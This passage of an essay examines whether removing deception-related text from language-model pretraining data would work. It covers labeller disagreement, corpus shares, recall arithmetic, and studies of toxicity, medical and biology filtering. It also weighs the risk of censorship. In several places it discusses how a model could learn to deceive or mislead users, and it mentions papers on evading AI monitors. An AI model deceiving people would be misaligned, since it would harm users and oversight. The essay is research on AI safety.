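The broad target is any text that is hard to predict without tracking false beliefs or opposed interests. The reason to consider it is that tracking beliefs can help a model predict text. Late in *Othello*, Othello sees Cassio with a handkerchief that he had given to his own wife, Desdemona. The audience knows that Iago planted it, but Othello takes it as proof of adultery. A model that tracked only the facts of the plot, and not what Othello believes, would predict his next lines poorly.

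One could state the broad target more exactly by imagining two models that are alike except that only one can track what people believe and want. A passage would belong to the target if

L(without tracking) − L(with tracking) > t,

where L is a model's loss on the passage and t is a chosen threshold. Nobody could run this test at present, because it needs a capable model that can't track beliefs, which is roughly what the filter is supposed to produce. Labellers would have to estimate the answer. None of the published proposals described earlier goes this far, but a developer would need the broad target if models learn to deceive mainly by combining general skills.

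Text involving deception and text involving strategic reasoning overlap, but neither category fully contains the other. For example, "He was convicted of fraud in 1998" depicts deceit, but a model can predict the sentence without tracking anyone's beliefs.

### Eight documents under each target

The table applies the targets to eight kinds of document. The verdicts are judgements that no panel of labellers has tested. "Disputed" means that careful people could follow the same instructions and reach different answers.

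| Document | Narrow: instructions for deceiving | Middle: depiction of deceit | Broad: needs tracking of false beliefs or opposed interests | Likely point of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene from *Othello* in which Iago stirs up Othello's jealousy | No | Yes | Yes | Whether such a detailed demonstration also instructs |
| Fraud-warning leaflet | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Whether a list of a fraudster's steps is a set of instructions |
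| Annotated chess game | No | Disputed | Yes | Whether setting a trap is deceit |
| Account of the Allied deception before D-Day | Disputed | Yes | Yes | How much practical detail turns a history into a manual |
| Detective story | No | Yes | Yes | Whether to label the scene or the whole book |
| Negotiation textbook | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Whether hiding or misstating one's limit is deceit |
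| Election reporting | No | Disputed | Yes | Whether an accusation of lying depicts a lie |
| Phishing script | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Whether such formulaic text requires any tracking of beliefs |

The phishing script is the only document that clearly meets the narrow definition, but it may not meet the broad one. Phishing scripts tend to follow a formula: greeting, warning, deadline and link. A model could learn to predict this formula from earlier examples without representing what the victim believes. Filtering out every phishing script might therefore have little effect on belief modelling.

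A fraud-warning leaflet might explain that criminals phone people, claim to work for their bank's fraud team, and ask them to move their savings to a "safe account". A few changes of wording would turn this explanation into a script for the scam. Labellers who judge the leaflet by its writer's purpose would keep it and leave the method in the corpus, while those who judge it by what a reader could do with it would remove a document meant to protect people.

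Histories of D-Day differ in how much they teach about deception. The Allies convinced German commanders that the main landing would come near Calais instead of in Normandy, partly by using dummy equipment and double agents. A paragraph on this in a school textbook teaches nobody how to deceive, but a long book on how British officers made their double agents believable might. No obvious line separates the two kinds of text.

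Whether the negotiation textbook counts as deception depends on a question that philosophers dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Carson argues that two hardened negotiators who misstate their limits, and each expect the other to do so, are not lying, because neither vouches for the truth of what he says. Carson concedes that standard dictionary definitions would count these statements as lies. Labellers could side with either view, and they would also have to decide how to label the milder advice never to reveal one's lowest price.

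A deception filter could arguably cover chess, because a player who offers a pawn as bait comes close to meeting the definition of deception that Chen, Fang and colleagues use. The opponent wrongly believes that the pawn is safe and so takes it, which benefits the player who offered it. Many people would still say this isn't deceit, since nothing on the board is hidden. Park and colleagues do count feints as deception in the video game StarCraft II, where players can't see the whole map.

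In election reporting, the facts may be in dispute. If one candidate accuses another of lying about taxes, a labeller can flag the accusation whether or not it is true, or try to decide who is right. Deciding who is right would bring the labellers' politics into the corpus.

Detective stories are hard to filter chunk by chunk. O'Brien and colleagues split long documents into chunks and removed a document if any chunk scored above the threshold. In a novel, the murderer's false alibi may look like an ordinary statement until the confession in the last chapter. A classifier would probably miss the alibi but flag the confession, and the filter would then remove the whole book.

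### How often labellers disagree

Studies of manipulation in conversation give some idea of how much disagreement to expect. In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave 17 students tutorials and written instructions, then asked them whether dialogues from films contained mental manipulation. Three students judged each of the 4,000 dialogues, and all three agreed on 2,915 of them (73%).

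Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. A statistic called Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is how often two labellers of the same dialogue agreed and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. When the three students split, one of the three possible pairs still agreed, so P is (2,915 + 1,085/3) / 4,000, or about 0.82. The published totals imply that about 66% of all answers were "yes", which gives a Pₑ of 0.66² + 0.34², or about 0.55. Kappa is then about 0.60, in line with the 0.596 that Wang and colleagues report. They had expected only moderate agreement because they consider the judgement very subjective.

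Agreement may be even lower when labellers have to name the kind of manipulation. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.429 among five labellers who chose from eleven techniques and a "non-manipulative" option. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the labellers had different tasks and data.

Neither study tested labels for deception itself. Wang and colleagues also selected dialogues likely to contain manipulation, so their students probably saw more hard cases than they would have in random web pages. But a high-recall filter has to classify exactly these hard cases.

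Using a language model as the labeller doesn't avoid the problem. When Wang and colleagues checked 1,378 dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged as manipulative, they agreed with it on only 464, a precision of about 34%. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones would probably follow the instructions better. But they would still have to apply somebody's view of the disputed cases, and errors from that view would be systematic.

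### Compared with a virology protocol

As with medical text, a labeller can judge a virology protocol by its subject, such as growing or altering a virus, without asking whether the writer was honest or what the intended reader already believed. Biologists could still disagree about whether a technique is dangerous enough to remove, but they would be looking at the same facts and arguing about where to set the limit. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that drawing such boundaries usually leaves grey areas.

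Nearly all the team's labelled documents were scientific papers, but they wanted a classifier that could also recognize dangerous biology in other kinds of text. To make extra training examples, they had a language model write three new versions of every target paper, as lectures, exams or articles, and gave each version the same label as the original. This was reasonable because rewriting a paper as a lecture doesn't change the facts about a virus.

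The same procedure would produce doubtful labels for deception. If a language model rewrote a phishing script as a warning leaflet, labellers using the narrow target would no longer agree on whether to remove it. If it rewrote *Othello* as a one-page plot summary, the summary would still fall under the middle target but would omit most of what the play could teach a model about insinuation.

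## How much of a corpus the filter would remove and what would slip through

How much text a filter removes depends on how common its target is as well as on how good its classifier is. O'Brien and colleagues lost about 1% of their web pages when they removed only the documents that their classifier rated more likely than not to be dangerous biology. The share for deception depends on whether the developer wants to remove instructions for deceiving, depictions of deceit, or all text that is hard to predict without tracking false beliefs or opposed interests. Nobody seems to have measured how common any of these targets is, so an estimate has to start from what web corpora contain.

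### What a web corpus contains

Most pretraining text now comes from web crawls, such as the public archive Common Crawl. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) took 200 billion tokens of this archive, already stripped of junk and duplicates, and sorted the pages by topic and by format, with 24 categories for each. They had language models label samples of pages, then trained a small classifier to imitate the labels and sort the rest. On pages where the best labelling model was confident, the classifier chose the same topic 93.5% of the time.

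The table gives the shares of six topics in which deceit and strategy are common, before and after two widely used quality filters. FineWeb-Edu selects pages for their educational value. The DCLM filter mostly favours text that resembles conversations with GPT-4.

| Topic | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
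| Finance and business | 7.5% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Literature | 4.9% | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| Crime and law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Total | 34.5% | 22.5% | 42.8% |

History makes up a little over 2% of the cleaned corpus, which brings the total for seven topics to about 37%. A developer's choice of quality filter can nearly double or halve the share of these topics before any filtering for deception. The DCLM filter also raises the share of creative writing from 1.9% to 5.4%.

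A topic's share of the corpus is only an upper limit on how much target text that topic contains. Politics makes up 7.9% of the cleaned corpus, but that includes pages with no deception in them, such as a list of the stages a bill must pass through. Deceit also appears outside these seven topics, partly because Wettig and colleagues sorted stories by subject, so an extract from a book about a first date counts as social life. Their literature topic also includes linguistics and philosophy.

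These figures also leave out books, which some developers add to their web text. Almost every novel in a collection could depict deceit at some point. There seems to be no comparable breakdown of developers' book collections, so the share of fiction in them is unknown.

### A rough size for each target

Instructions for deceiving would mostly be in tutorials (3.6% of the cleaned corpus), academic writing (2.7%) and spam (2.2%). Since the tutorials include cooking recipes and home repairs, and few academic papers are about how to mislead someone, such instructions probably make up well below 1% of the corpus. The AI papers on scheming that Anthropic's researchers proposed removing would be a tiny part of that.

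Depictions of deceit are much more common, but any figure for them is a guess. If a quarter of the text in the seven topics depicted deceit, along with a twentieth of everything else, the middle target would be

0.25 × 37% + 0.05 × 63% ≈ 12%

of the corpus. For the broad target, suppose that half of the text in the seven topics and a fifth of the rest is hard to predict without tracking beliefs or opposed interests. That gives about 31%. The fifth may sound high, but personal blogs make up 22.9% of the corpus and comment sections another 8.3%, and people in both spend a lot of time explaining, resenting and misreading one another. Someone else could reasonably halve or double these guesses. It would be much harder to argue the broad target down to the 1% or so that made biology convenient.

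Direct measurements of deceptive text are scarce and don't match what the filter targets. *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012) attempts one for online reviews. It notes that researchers had generally relied on asking people about their own lies, because readers are bad at spotting deceptive messages from the words alone. It illustrates the problem with two glowing reviews of the same Chicago hotel, one truthful and one fake. Even a perfect count of fake reviews would help little in estimating how much text the filter targets, because a fake review neither teaches deception nor depicts it, and a model learning to predict the next word processes it like any other hotel review.

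*50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns* (2025) reports a much larger number, finding deceptive design on 375 of 765 websites, or 49%. Deceptive design means interfaces that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. But much of that deception lies in the layout of buttons and boxes, which disappears when a developer extracts the text. *What's in the Box?* (2021) examined the text of Common Crawl and found hate speech and sexually explicit material that had survived filtering. Readers can recognize both from the text alone, without knowing whether the writer believed it.

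### What happens when the target is common

Suppose 1% of a corpus of one million documents is target text, and a filter has a recall of 95% but also wrongly removes 5% of harmless documents. The filter would remove 9,500 of the 10,000 target documents and 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones. In total, it would remove 5.9% of the corpus and miss 500 target documents.

If 30% of the corpus is target text, the same filter removes 285,000 target documents and 35,000 harmless ones. The developer loses 32% of the corpus, and 15,000 target documents remain.

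In general, if p is the share of documents that are target text, r the recall and f the share of harmless documents wrongly removed, then

share of the corpus removed = pr + (1 − p)f

share of the corpus that is surviving target text = p(1 − r).

The table applies these formulas to three values of p, keeping r at 95% and f at 5%.

| Target share of corpus | Corpus removed | Precision | Target documents left | Recall needed to leave only 500 |
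|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 16% | 500 | 95% |
| 10% | 14% | 68% | 5,000 | 99.5% |
| 30% | 32% | 89% | 15,000 | 99.83% |

Precision is a misleading measure of the filter here. As the target becomes more common, precision rises from 16% to 89%, but the developer loses over five times as much text and leaves thirty times as many target documents behind. Precision measures only whether the removed documents matched the labelling instructions, not whether they were needed to train the model for something else. A history of D-Day may be a correct removal under the middle target and also one of the better accounts of the war in the corpus.

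The distinction affects what a developer can do about the loss. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters removed a lot of text, which might change a model's behaviour in ways that standard tests don't detect. They call this a tractable engineering problem and expect it to shrink as classifiers improve. They are probably right about biology. In the example with 1% target text, a perfect classifier would cut the loss from 5.9% of the corpus to 1%. With 30% target text, it would only cut the loss from 32% to 30%, because nearly all of the lost documents are ones the developer meant to remove.

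A developer can make up the lost volume by training on the remaining text more than once. O'Brien and colleagues went through their filtered corpus slightly more than once so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. After a 32% loss, a developer would have to go through the remaining text about one and a half times. This restores the amount of training but adds no new examples of what the filter removed.

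Long documents make matters worse. Suppose that each passage of a document has a 2% chance of depicting deceit, independently of the others. The chance that a document of n passages contains at least one such depiction is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which comes to 2% for a single passage, 33% for twenty and 87% for a hundred. A filter that drops a document whenever any part of it scores too high would therefore remove most long documents, even though only one passage in fifty was target text. Real depictions of deceit cluster together, so the true figures would be lower, but novels, biographies and court reports would still be much more likely to go than recipes.

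### How little has to slip through

Even a few documents that survive a filter may not be harmless. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from stray phrases in English documents. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe training it on slightly over 8 million documents, about 40 gigabytes of text. They had deliberately removed pages that weren't in English, which amounted to a document filter for French. When they ran a language detector over the result, it found only 10 megabytes of French, or 0.025% of the corpus. That was about 500 times less French than earlier researchers had typically used for translation systems that learn without translated examples.

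To test GPT-2's French, the team prompted it with a few pairs of English and French sentences, followed by a new sentence to translate. They scored its translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English, better than several systems designed to learn translation without translated examples, though the best such system scored 33.5. From English into French it scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its equivalent in an automatically built dictionary.

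One of the English pages in GPT-2's corpus quotes a Canadian politician's French post and translates it as "Lie lie and something will always remain." Others explain a French word for perfume or how the French ask a question. A model can learn very efficiently from phrases like these because the translation is right beside them. Radford and colleagues attribute GPT-2's better score when translating into English to its strong command of English. Because it already knew English so well, it needed to learn only a little French.

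The same kind of leakage occurs in larger models. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) examined the 780 billion tokens used to train PaLM, a Google language model. It found that 1.4% of the natural-language training examples contained more than one language, and that the corpus included over 30 million translation pairs that nobody had deliberately added. This accidental bilingual text partly explained how well smaller language models could translate.

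If 1% of the documents in the invented corpus are target text, the 500 that survive filtering make up 0.05% of what remains, about twice the share of French left in GPT-2's corpus. If 30% are, the 15,000 survivors make up 2.2%, nearly 90 times the French share. The comparison is loose because the French share is measured in bytes and the others in documents. Deceit may also be harder to learn than basic French, and GPT-2's French was poor. Still, a fairly small model learned some French from text that its developers had tried to exclude, and a model with more parameters might need even fewer examples.

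### Why filtering single tokens would help less

Rathi and Radford cite the GPT-2 case to argue for filtering tokens, since a token filter can cut a French phrase and keep the English page around it. It could also cut the one passage about a fraud from a biography and keep the rest, which would avoid much of the damage that document filters do to long texts.

French and medicine suit this method because a token and the words near it are usually enough to identify them. "Virus" can mean an infection or malicious software, so Rathi and Radford built a classifier that reads the text on both sides of each token. They also extended medical labels to neighbouring words, so the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

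Suppose a suspect in a novel tells the police, "I was at my sister's all night," and two hundred pages later the sister mentions that she spent that week in Spain. Only the later passage shows that the suspect lied. Honest people use the suspect's words all the time, so a model would learn to produce them even if the filter cut every false alibi from the corpus.

It isn't obvious which tokens a token filter should cut from a crime novel in which a suspect gives the police a false alibi. The filter could let the model read the alibi without training it to predict those words, but the model would still learn to predict what the police do next, which depends on their believing the suspect. The filter could instead replace the alibi with a placeholder, but later chapters would repeat, test and disprove the story. Cutting those chapters as well would remove most of the plot, which is close to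 removing the whole book, as a document filter would.

The classifier might also never get both halves of the lie in the same input. The one that Wettig and colleagues trained reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time, and the models that labelled its examples read at most 50,000 characters of a page. Those limits are enough for sorting web pages by topic, but a full-length novel has several hundred thousand characters. A developer could use a classifier that reads whole books, but it would need more compute for every long document in the corpus, and it would still have to follow the plot well enough to detect the contradiction.

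Rathi and Radford describe a similar difficulty with toxic language. They trained their models to refuse medical questions, and a model that had seen placeholders instead of medical tokens refused about twice as often as an unfiltered one. They think this was easy for the filtered model because it only had to distinguish tokens it had trained on from tokens it hadn't. Toxic text is harder for a filtered model to recognize because the same words also occur in harmless text, and the words of a lie can be even more ordinary.

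Token filtering would work better on text with its own vocabulary, such as a manual on phishing or a paper about evading an AI monitor. If it targeted deception more broadly, it might remove words like "lied", "forged" and "pretended" but miss the false statements those words describe. A model trained on the filtered text might then be worse at discussing deception but still able to deceive nearly as well.

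### Filtering harder and training a larger model

The best reply to these problems is to set a very low threshold and train a model large enough to learn the harmless subjects from whatever text remains, as Rathi and Radford suggest for poor classifiers. In the invented corpus with 30% target text, suppose the developer lowers the threshold until recall reaches 99.83%, and the filter then wrongly removes 40% of harmless documents. It would remove about 580,000 documents, or 58% of the corpus. Only 500 of the remaining 420,500 documents would be target text. If a larger model could learn everything it needed from the remaining documents, the developer might accept the loss.

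This assumes that the remaining documents still contain good examples of every ability the developer wants to keep. That is plausible for medicine and biology, because a model can learn how cells divide from pages that never mention a patient. It is less plausible for deception, because the harmless documents a low threshold removed would be the ones that most resembled deception, such as advice on difficult conversations, accounts of misunderstandings and reports of negotiations. Product pages, lists of links and tables of data would be much more likely to remain. A larger model can learn more from each example of an honest negotiation, but it still needs some examples.

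The reply also depends on a larger model's efficiency helping it more with harmless text than with target text. A model that can learn tact from a handful of conversations may be able to learn manipulation just as quickly. Rathi and Radford found that efficiency helped more with harmless text when the target was medicine, but the text that remained in their experiments taught little medicine. Removing all the text that teaches a model to represent what other people believe would make it worse at ordinary work with people, while leaving enough to teach this would also teach it much of what a deceiver needs.

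An experiment by Wettig and colleagues provides weak evidence of the second problem. They changed the mix of topics in a corpus to improve a model's scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense. The new mix cut literature to about 30% of its original share and roughly halved entertainment, games and business. Average accuracy on nine tests rose from 51.6% to 53.7%, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed a drop from 49.9% to 47.8% on Social IQa, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations. A two-point drop on one test could easily be chance, and the new mix also changed the shares of many other topics.

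## What the filtered model would lose

Text about deceit has honest uses, so a model that never read any would be worse at some things its developer wants it to do. How much worse depends on what the filter targets. The table lists the text and abilities most at risk under each of the three targets. These entries are judgements, since nobody appears to have trained a model on a corpus filtered in any of these ways.

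| Target | Useful text the filter might remove | Abilities most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: instructions for deceiving | Phishing examples, some fraud warnings, papers on evading AI monitors | Recognizing scams, security work, testing monitors |
| Middle: depictions of deceit | Novels, histories of war and espionage, reports of trials and elections | Following a plot, explaining history and politics, noticing that someone is manipulating a user |
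| Broad: text that needs tracking of false beliefs or opposed interests | Negotiation textbooks, advice columns, accounts of misunderstandings | Negotiation, mediation, teaching, everyday tact |

Even the narrow filter could weaken fraud detection. Suppose an office worker pastes in an email, apparently from her finance director, asking her to pay a new supplier within the hour and saying he can't take calls. A good assistant would tell her to call him on a number she already has. The developer could teach that advice as a rule, but a rule covers only the cases its writer foresaw. A model that had read many scams might also recognize the same urgency and unreachable sender in a message about school fees.

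Security teams often test their own staff with simulated phishing emails. A model needs the same skill to write these as to write real ones, so a filter that removed the criminal use would also remove the legitimate one.

The middle filter would leave gaps in ordinary knowledge. A model could still learn from a list of presidents when Richard Nixon resigned, but the reason involves a cover-up, so the filter would remove most of the pages that explain it. The model might also fail people who need help. A woman might tell an assistant that her boyfriend denies conversations she clearly remembers and says her friends are turning her against him. She doesn't call this manipulation, so the model has to recognize the pattern itself, but the filter would have removed much of the text that describes it.

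The broad filter would do the most damage to tasks that involve two parties. For example, someone preparing to ask for a raise might want the model to play the manager. To do this well, the model has to keep track of what the manager wants, what he knows about the employee's other offers, and how much he would concede.

A developer could reduce these losses by keeping two versions of the model. Rathi and Radford suggest this for dangerous knowledge, with a filtered version for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. They think the developer could make the second version fairly cheaply by training the filtered model on the missing material. Fraud investigators could use the fully capable version, but the office worker and the woman with the controlling boyfriend, as members of the public, would get the filtered one. Restricting access also works best against malicious users.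 If the developer is worried that the model itself might mislead people, a version that can deceive remains a risk even when only trusted users have access to it.

### Whether fiction teaches models about beliefs

The most serious loss would be the ability to model what others believe, because so many other abilities depend on it. Novels seem a likely source of this ability, since they constantly describe what characters think and where they are mistaken, but no published experiment appears to isolate the effect of fiction or social text on it in language models.

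In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues divided the Pile, a public corpus, into nine domains. They trained nine models of 1.5 billion parameters, each with a different domain left out, then trained each model to answer questions and tested it on 27 question sets. Removing books, about 7% of the corpus, lowered the average score by 2.7%. Only removing Common Crawl web pages, about 27% of the corpus, lowered it more.

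Scores on common-sense questions fell by 6.5% without books, but they fell almost as much without biomedical papers (5.9%) or computer code (5.8%), which contain little about people. The drop without books therefore doesn't show that novels taught the model how people behave. The books also included non-fiction, and the team did not test whether the models could track false beliefs. The experiment shows that books are valuable for their size, but not that stories are the reason. Wettig's team saw social reasoning drop after cutting literature and entertainment, but that doesn't settle the question either.

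### What happened when researchers removed toxic text

Experiments with toxic language, such as insults, threats and obscenity, give a better idea of the side effects. As with deceit, developers want a model to recognize toxic language but not to produce it.

Longpre and colleagues scored the documents in a web corpus for toxicity, removed the most toxic ones, and trained models on the rest. As they filtered more heavily, the models produced less toxic text but became worse at identifying it. Fine-tuning every model on labelled examples of toxic language before testing did not make up for what the filtered models had missed in pretraining. The best detectors came from the reverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents. The team concluded that developers should prioritise detection during pretraining and use other methods to curb toxic output afterwards.

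The filters also did some harm to unrelated abilities. The harshest kept 61% of the corpus and lowered the average question-answering score by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues warn that having less training text might explain the drop. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since a filter for writing quality kept only 46% of the corpus and raised the average by 0.7%.

A deception filter could produce a similar trade-off, with a model that lies less readily but is easier to fool. Clarke conceded this when he proposed such a filter. The loss would matter to developers as well as users, because developers use language models to label training text and monitor other AI systems. A model that had read little about deceit might do both jobs badly.

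In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about one billion parameters on a clean web corpus to which they deliberately added toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and raised 4chan's share of the mixture from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

They then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. One was steering, which finds a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes. Another was direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of post-training that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% forum text. The first test uses passages about minority groups, and the second unfinished passages chosen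 to draw out toxic endings. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher loss on ordinary text means more damage to general ability.

| Treatment | Training text | Toxicity, first test | Toxicity, second test | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% 4chan | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | Clean | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% 4chan | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
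| Strong steering | Clean | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| Strong steering | 10% 4chan | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| DPO | Clean | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 10% 4chan | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic at first, but every treatment in the table left it less toxic than the clean model. The comparison is fairest for weak steering and DPO, which reduced the two models' general ability by about the same amount. Strong steering reduced it much more in the model trained on 4chan. Above 10% 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the steered clean model.

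Li and colleagues think a model that rarely meets a concept represents it in a tangled way. They define the entanglement of feature i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other feature j,

where each v is a direction of length one in the model's internal activity. A value of 0 means that the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, some overlap was unavoidable. The features that appeared rarely in the training data overlapped most, and their entanglement fell as the team added examples of them. Steering a model away from a tangled concept also disturbs whatever shares its direction.

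If the same is true of deception, removing most text about lying could make honesty training less effective. This is a guess from one case, and Li and colleagues leave to future work whether their result holds for other traits.

They also attacked their models with 200 harmful requests, adding automatically generated text designed to defeat refusals. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the model trained partly on 4chan, so clean training text alone gave almost no protection. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, but with 200 requests that gap could be chance.

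In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with filtering out harmful text more generally. They scored web pages for safety from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on only the pages that scored 0. They taught this model and an unfiltered one to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned both on school mathematics. Such harmless training often weakens a model's refusals. Afterwards, the unfiltered model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the filtered one with 43.8%. Their average scores on nine standard tests were almost identical, at 42.8% and 42.7%, so those tests would not have revealed the difference.

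Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that never sees unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Rewriting some of the unsafe pages to explain their dangers, instead of removing them, lowered compliance to 33.6%. The five-point rise in compliance from filtering is small and appeared in one comparison, after a particular kind of fine-tuning, but it counts against the assumption that cleaner text must produce a safer model.

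### Knowledge, propensity and a skill in between

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues considered why removing biology worked when removing toxic text helps so little. They ran their own attacks on the models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtering did not consistently make the models harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. Prompts containing a few examples of the unwanted behaviour could also bring it out.

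The two earlier teams proposed that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this applies only to propensities, such as toxicity, and that filtering can still work against precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents.

The proposal fits the results so far, but nobody has tested it directly. The studies of toxicity and biology used different models, training text, attacks and measures of success, and any of these could explain part of the difference in their results. A fairer comparison would apply both kinds of filter to the same corpus and attack the resulting models in the same way.

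Deception involves specific knowledge, a propensity and a skill. A filter might keep a model from learning specific knowledge, such as which pretexts work on bank customers. The propensity is a readiness to mislead people, and the toxicity results are the better guide to how filtering would affect it. The skill is inventing a false story and keeping it believable. A model can be good or bad at this, as it can at medicine, but the skill requires few facts that appear only in specialized documents.

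Of everything researchers have tried to filter out, medicine is the closest to a skill. The documents that Glarou and Jaggi removed made up a fifth of their corpus, so a target need not be rare. Answering a medical question well takes some reasoning as well as facts, and filtering made models much worse at it by removing facts that the reasoning needed. A deceiver usually gets its most important facts from the conversation, so this result gives little reason to expect that filtering would weaken the ability to deceive.

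Worse, the model might lose more of its ability to detect deceit than of its ability to deceive. Detecting a scam often depends on having read about similar scams, whereas inventing one may require only a rough idea of what the victim expects. No experiment has measured both abilities in the same filtered model. If the gap were large, the filter would make the model's users easier to cheat without making the model much safer.

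### Why refusing medical questions was easy

Rathi and Radford's success with medical refusals suggests that a model can learn to refuse requests about a subject it barely knows. They fine-tuned their largest models, which were already trained to chat, to refuse health questions in a single sentence and answer general requests normally. They then tested the models on new examples of both kinds and repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

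The results depended on how the team had filtered the corpus:

- **Tokens replaced with a placeholder:** the model refused many more health questions than the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of general requests.
- **Tokens visible but excluded from the training loss:** the model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one, and it also answered general requests normally.
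- **Whole documents removed:** the model refused general requests almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned the distinction.

This fits Rathi and Radford's explanation that the first model could treat unfamiliar tokens as a cue to refuse. The second model had seen medical words as context, which may be why it did no better than the unfiltered one.

A further test supports their account. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could separate medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. But they were much worse in filtered models at separating neurology from infectious disease. Both subjects were unfamiliar to those models, so unfamiliarity no longer helped the classifiers tell them apart.

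With deception, honest and dishonest requests both look familiar to a filtered model. A model that had never seen the word "phishing" might learn to refuse any request that contained it, but a dishonest request can be made entirely of ordinary words. Suppose a user asks for a text message in which a daughter tells her mother that she has lost her phone and needs £900 for rent today. Criminals send messages like this to strangers, and real daughters occasionally send them to their mothers. To see why the request might be suspicious, the model has to know about the scam, and the filter would have removed that knowledge.

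Token filtering gave the best refusals in medicine, but it suits deception poorly because a lie can be spread across a whole book. A developer would more likely remove whole documents, which gave the worst refusals. Results for deception may differ from those for medicine, but a developer shouldn't count on getting the good refusals that token filtering produced.

### Who decides what counts as manipulation

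Some of the harm would be political. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that methods for controlling what AI systems write can serve censors as well as safety teams. They regard pretraining filtering as the hardest of these methods to misuse, because it requires enormous computing power and access to the whole training process. It also has the deepest effect, because a model can't report an event it never read about unless someone supplies the facts later. Keyword filters can remove particular names and events, and classifiers can remove whole viewpoints.

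Ball and Hackemann cite a *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies filter training text and compile lists of keywords that conflict with "core socialist values". Censorship can also affect models whose developers never intended it. Ball and Hackemann cite studies which found that Western models withheld some information when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, apparently because the Chinese government had shaped much of the text available in it.

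A deception filter would be especially open to this kind of misuse because manipulation is hard to define. Ball and Hackemann quote a dictionary definition: influencing someone to your own advantage, often without their knowing it. That covers much advertising and nearly every election campaign. A government could tell developers to treat unproven accusations against officials as manipulation, and the filter would then remove much of the reporting on corruption. The model would know less about the subject, and users would see no refusal to indicate that anything was missing.

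Ball and Hackemann reserve the word "misuse" for clear cases, in which someone violates human rights or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. A well-meant deception filter need not be misuse, but outsiders would still find it hard to check. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents they had removed, a sensible precaution with dangerous biology. If a developer withheld the novels, election coverage and histories of propaganda it had removed, nobody outside the company could tell whether the classifier had treated one party or country more harshly than another.

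An obvious reply is that no corpus is neutral, because developers already choose what their models read. Longpre and colleagues describe earlier research which found that the quality filter for OpenAI's GPT-3 favoured a style of writing associated with wealthier areas. The objection is also much weaker against a narrow filter. Removing templates for phishing emails takes few political judgements, and the developer could publish the labelling instructions without publishing the templates. But a filter for every depiction of deceit would need a policy on disputed elections, wars and scandals, and people on the losing side of each dispute would have good reason to object.

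## What the filtered model could still work out for itself

Suppose a developer built a perfect filter for the middle target, so that the corpus contained no depiction of deceit. Fraud trials, spy novels and *Othello* would be gone, but the corpus would still include accounts of honest mistakes, such as a news story about a misprinted timetable that sent forty passengers to the wrong platform. From other pages, the model would learn that people trust railway notices and that some travellers would like an empty carriage. If it reasoned well, it could infer that a traveller who wanted a carriage to himself could pin up a false notice, even though no page in the corpus described anyone doing so.

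### A bluff derived from the rules of a game

A small betting game shows how little such reasoning needs. A pot holds 100. One player, the bettor, looks at her hand, which is equally likely to be unbeatable or worthless. Her opponent can't see it, and his own hand beats only the worthless one. The bettor can bet 100 or decline. If she bets, he can fold and give her the pot, or call by putting in 100 of his own. If he calls, or if she declines to bet, they show their hands and the better hand wins the whole pot.

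Suppose the bettor plays honestly and bets only when her hand is unbeatable. An opponent who notices this folds to every bet. The bettor then wins 100 with the good hand and nothing with the bad one, for an average of 50.

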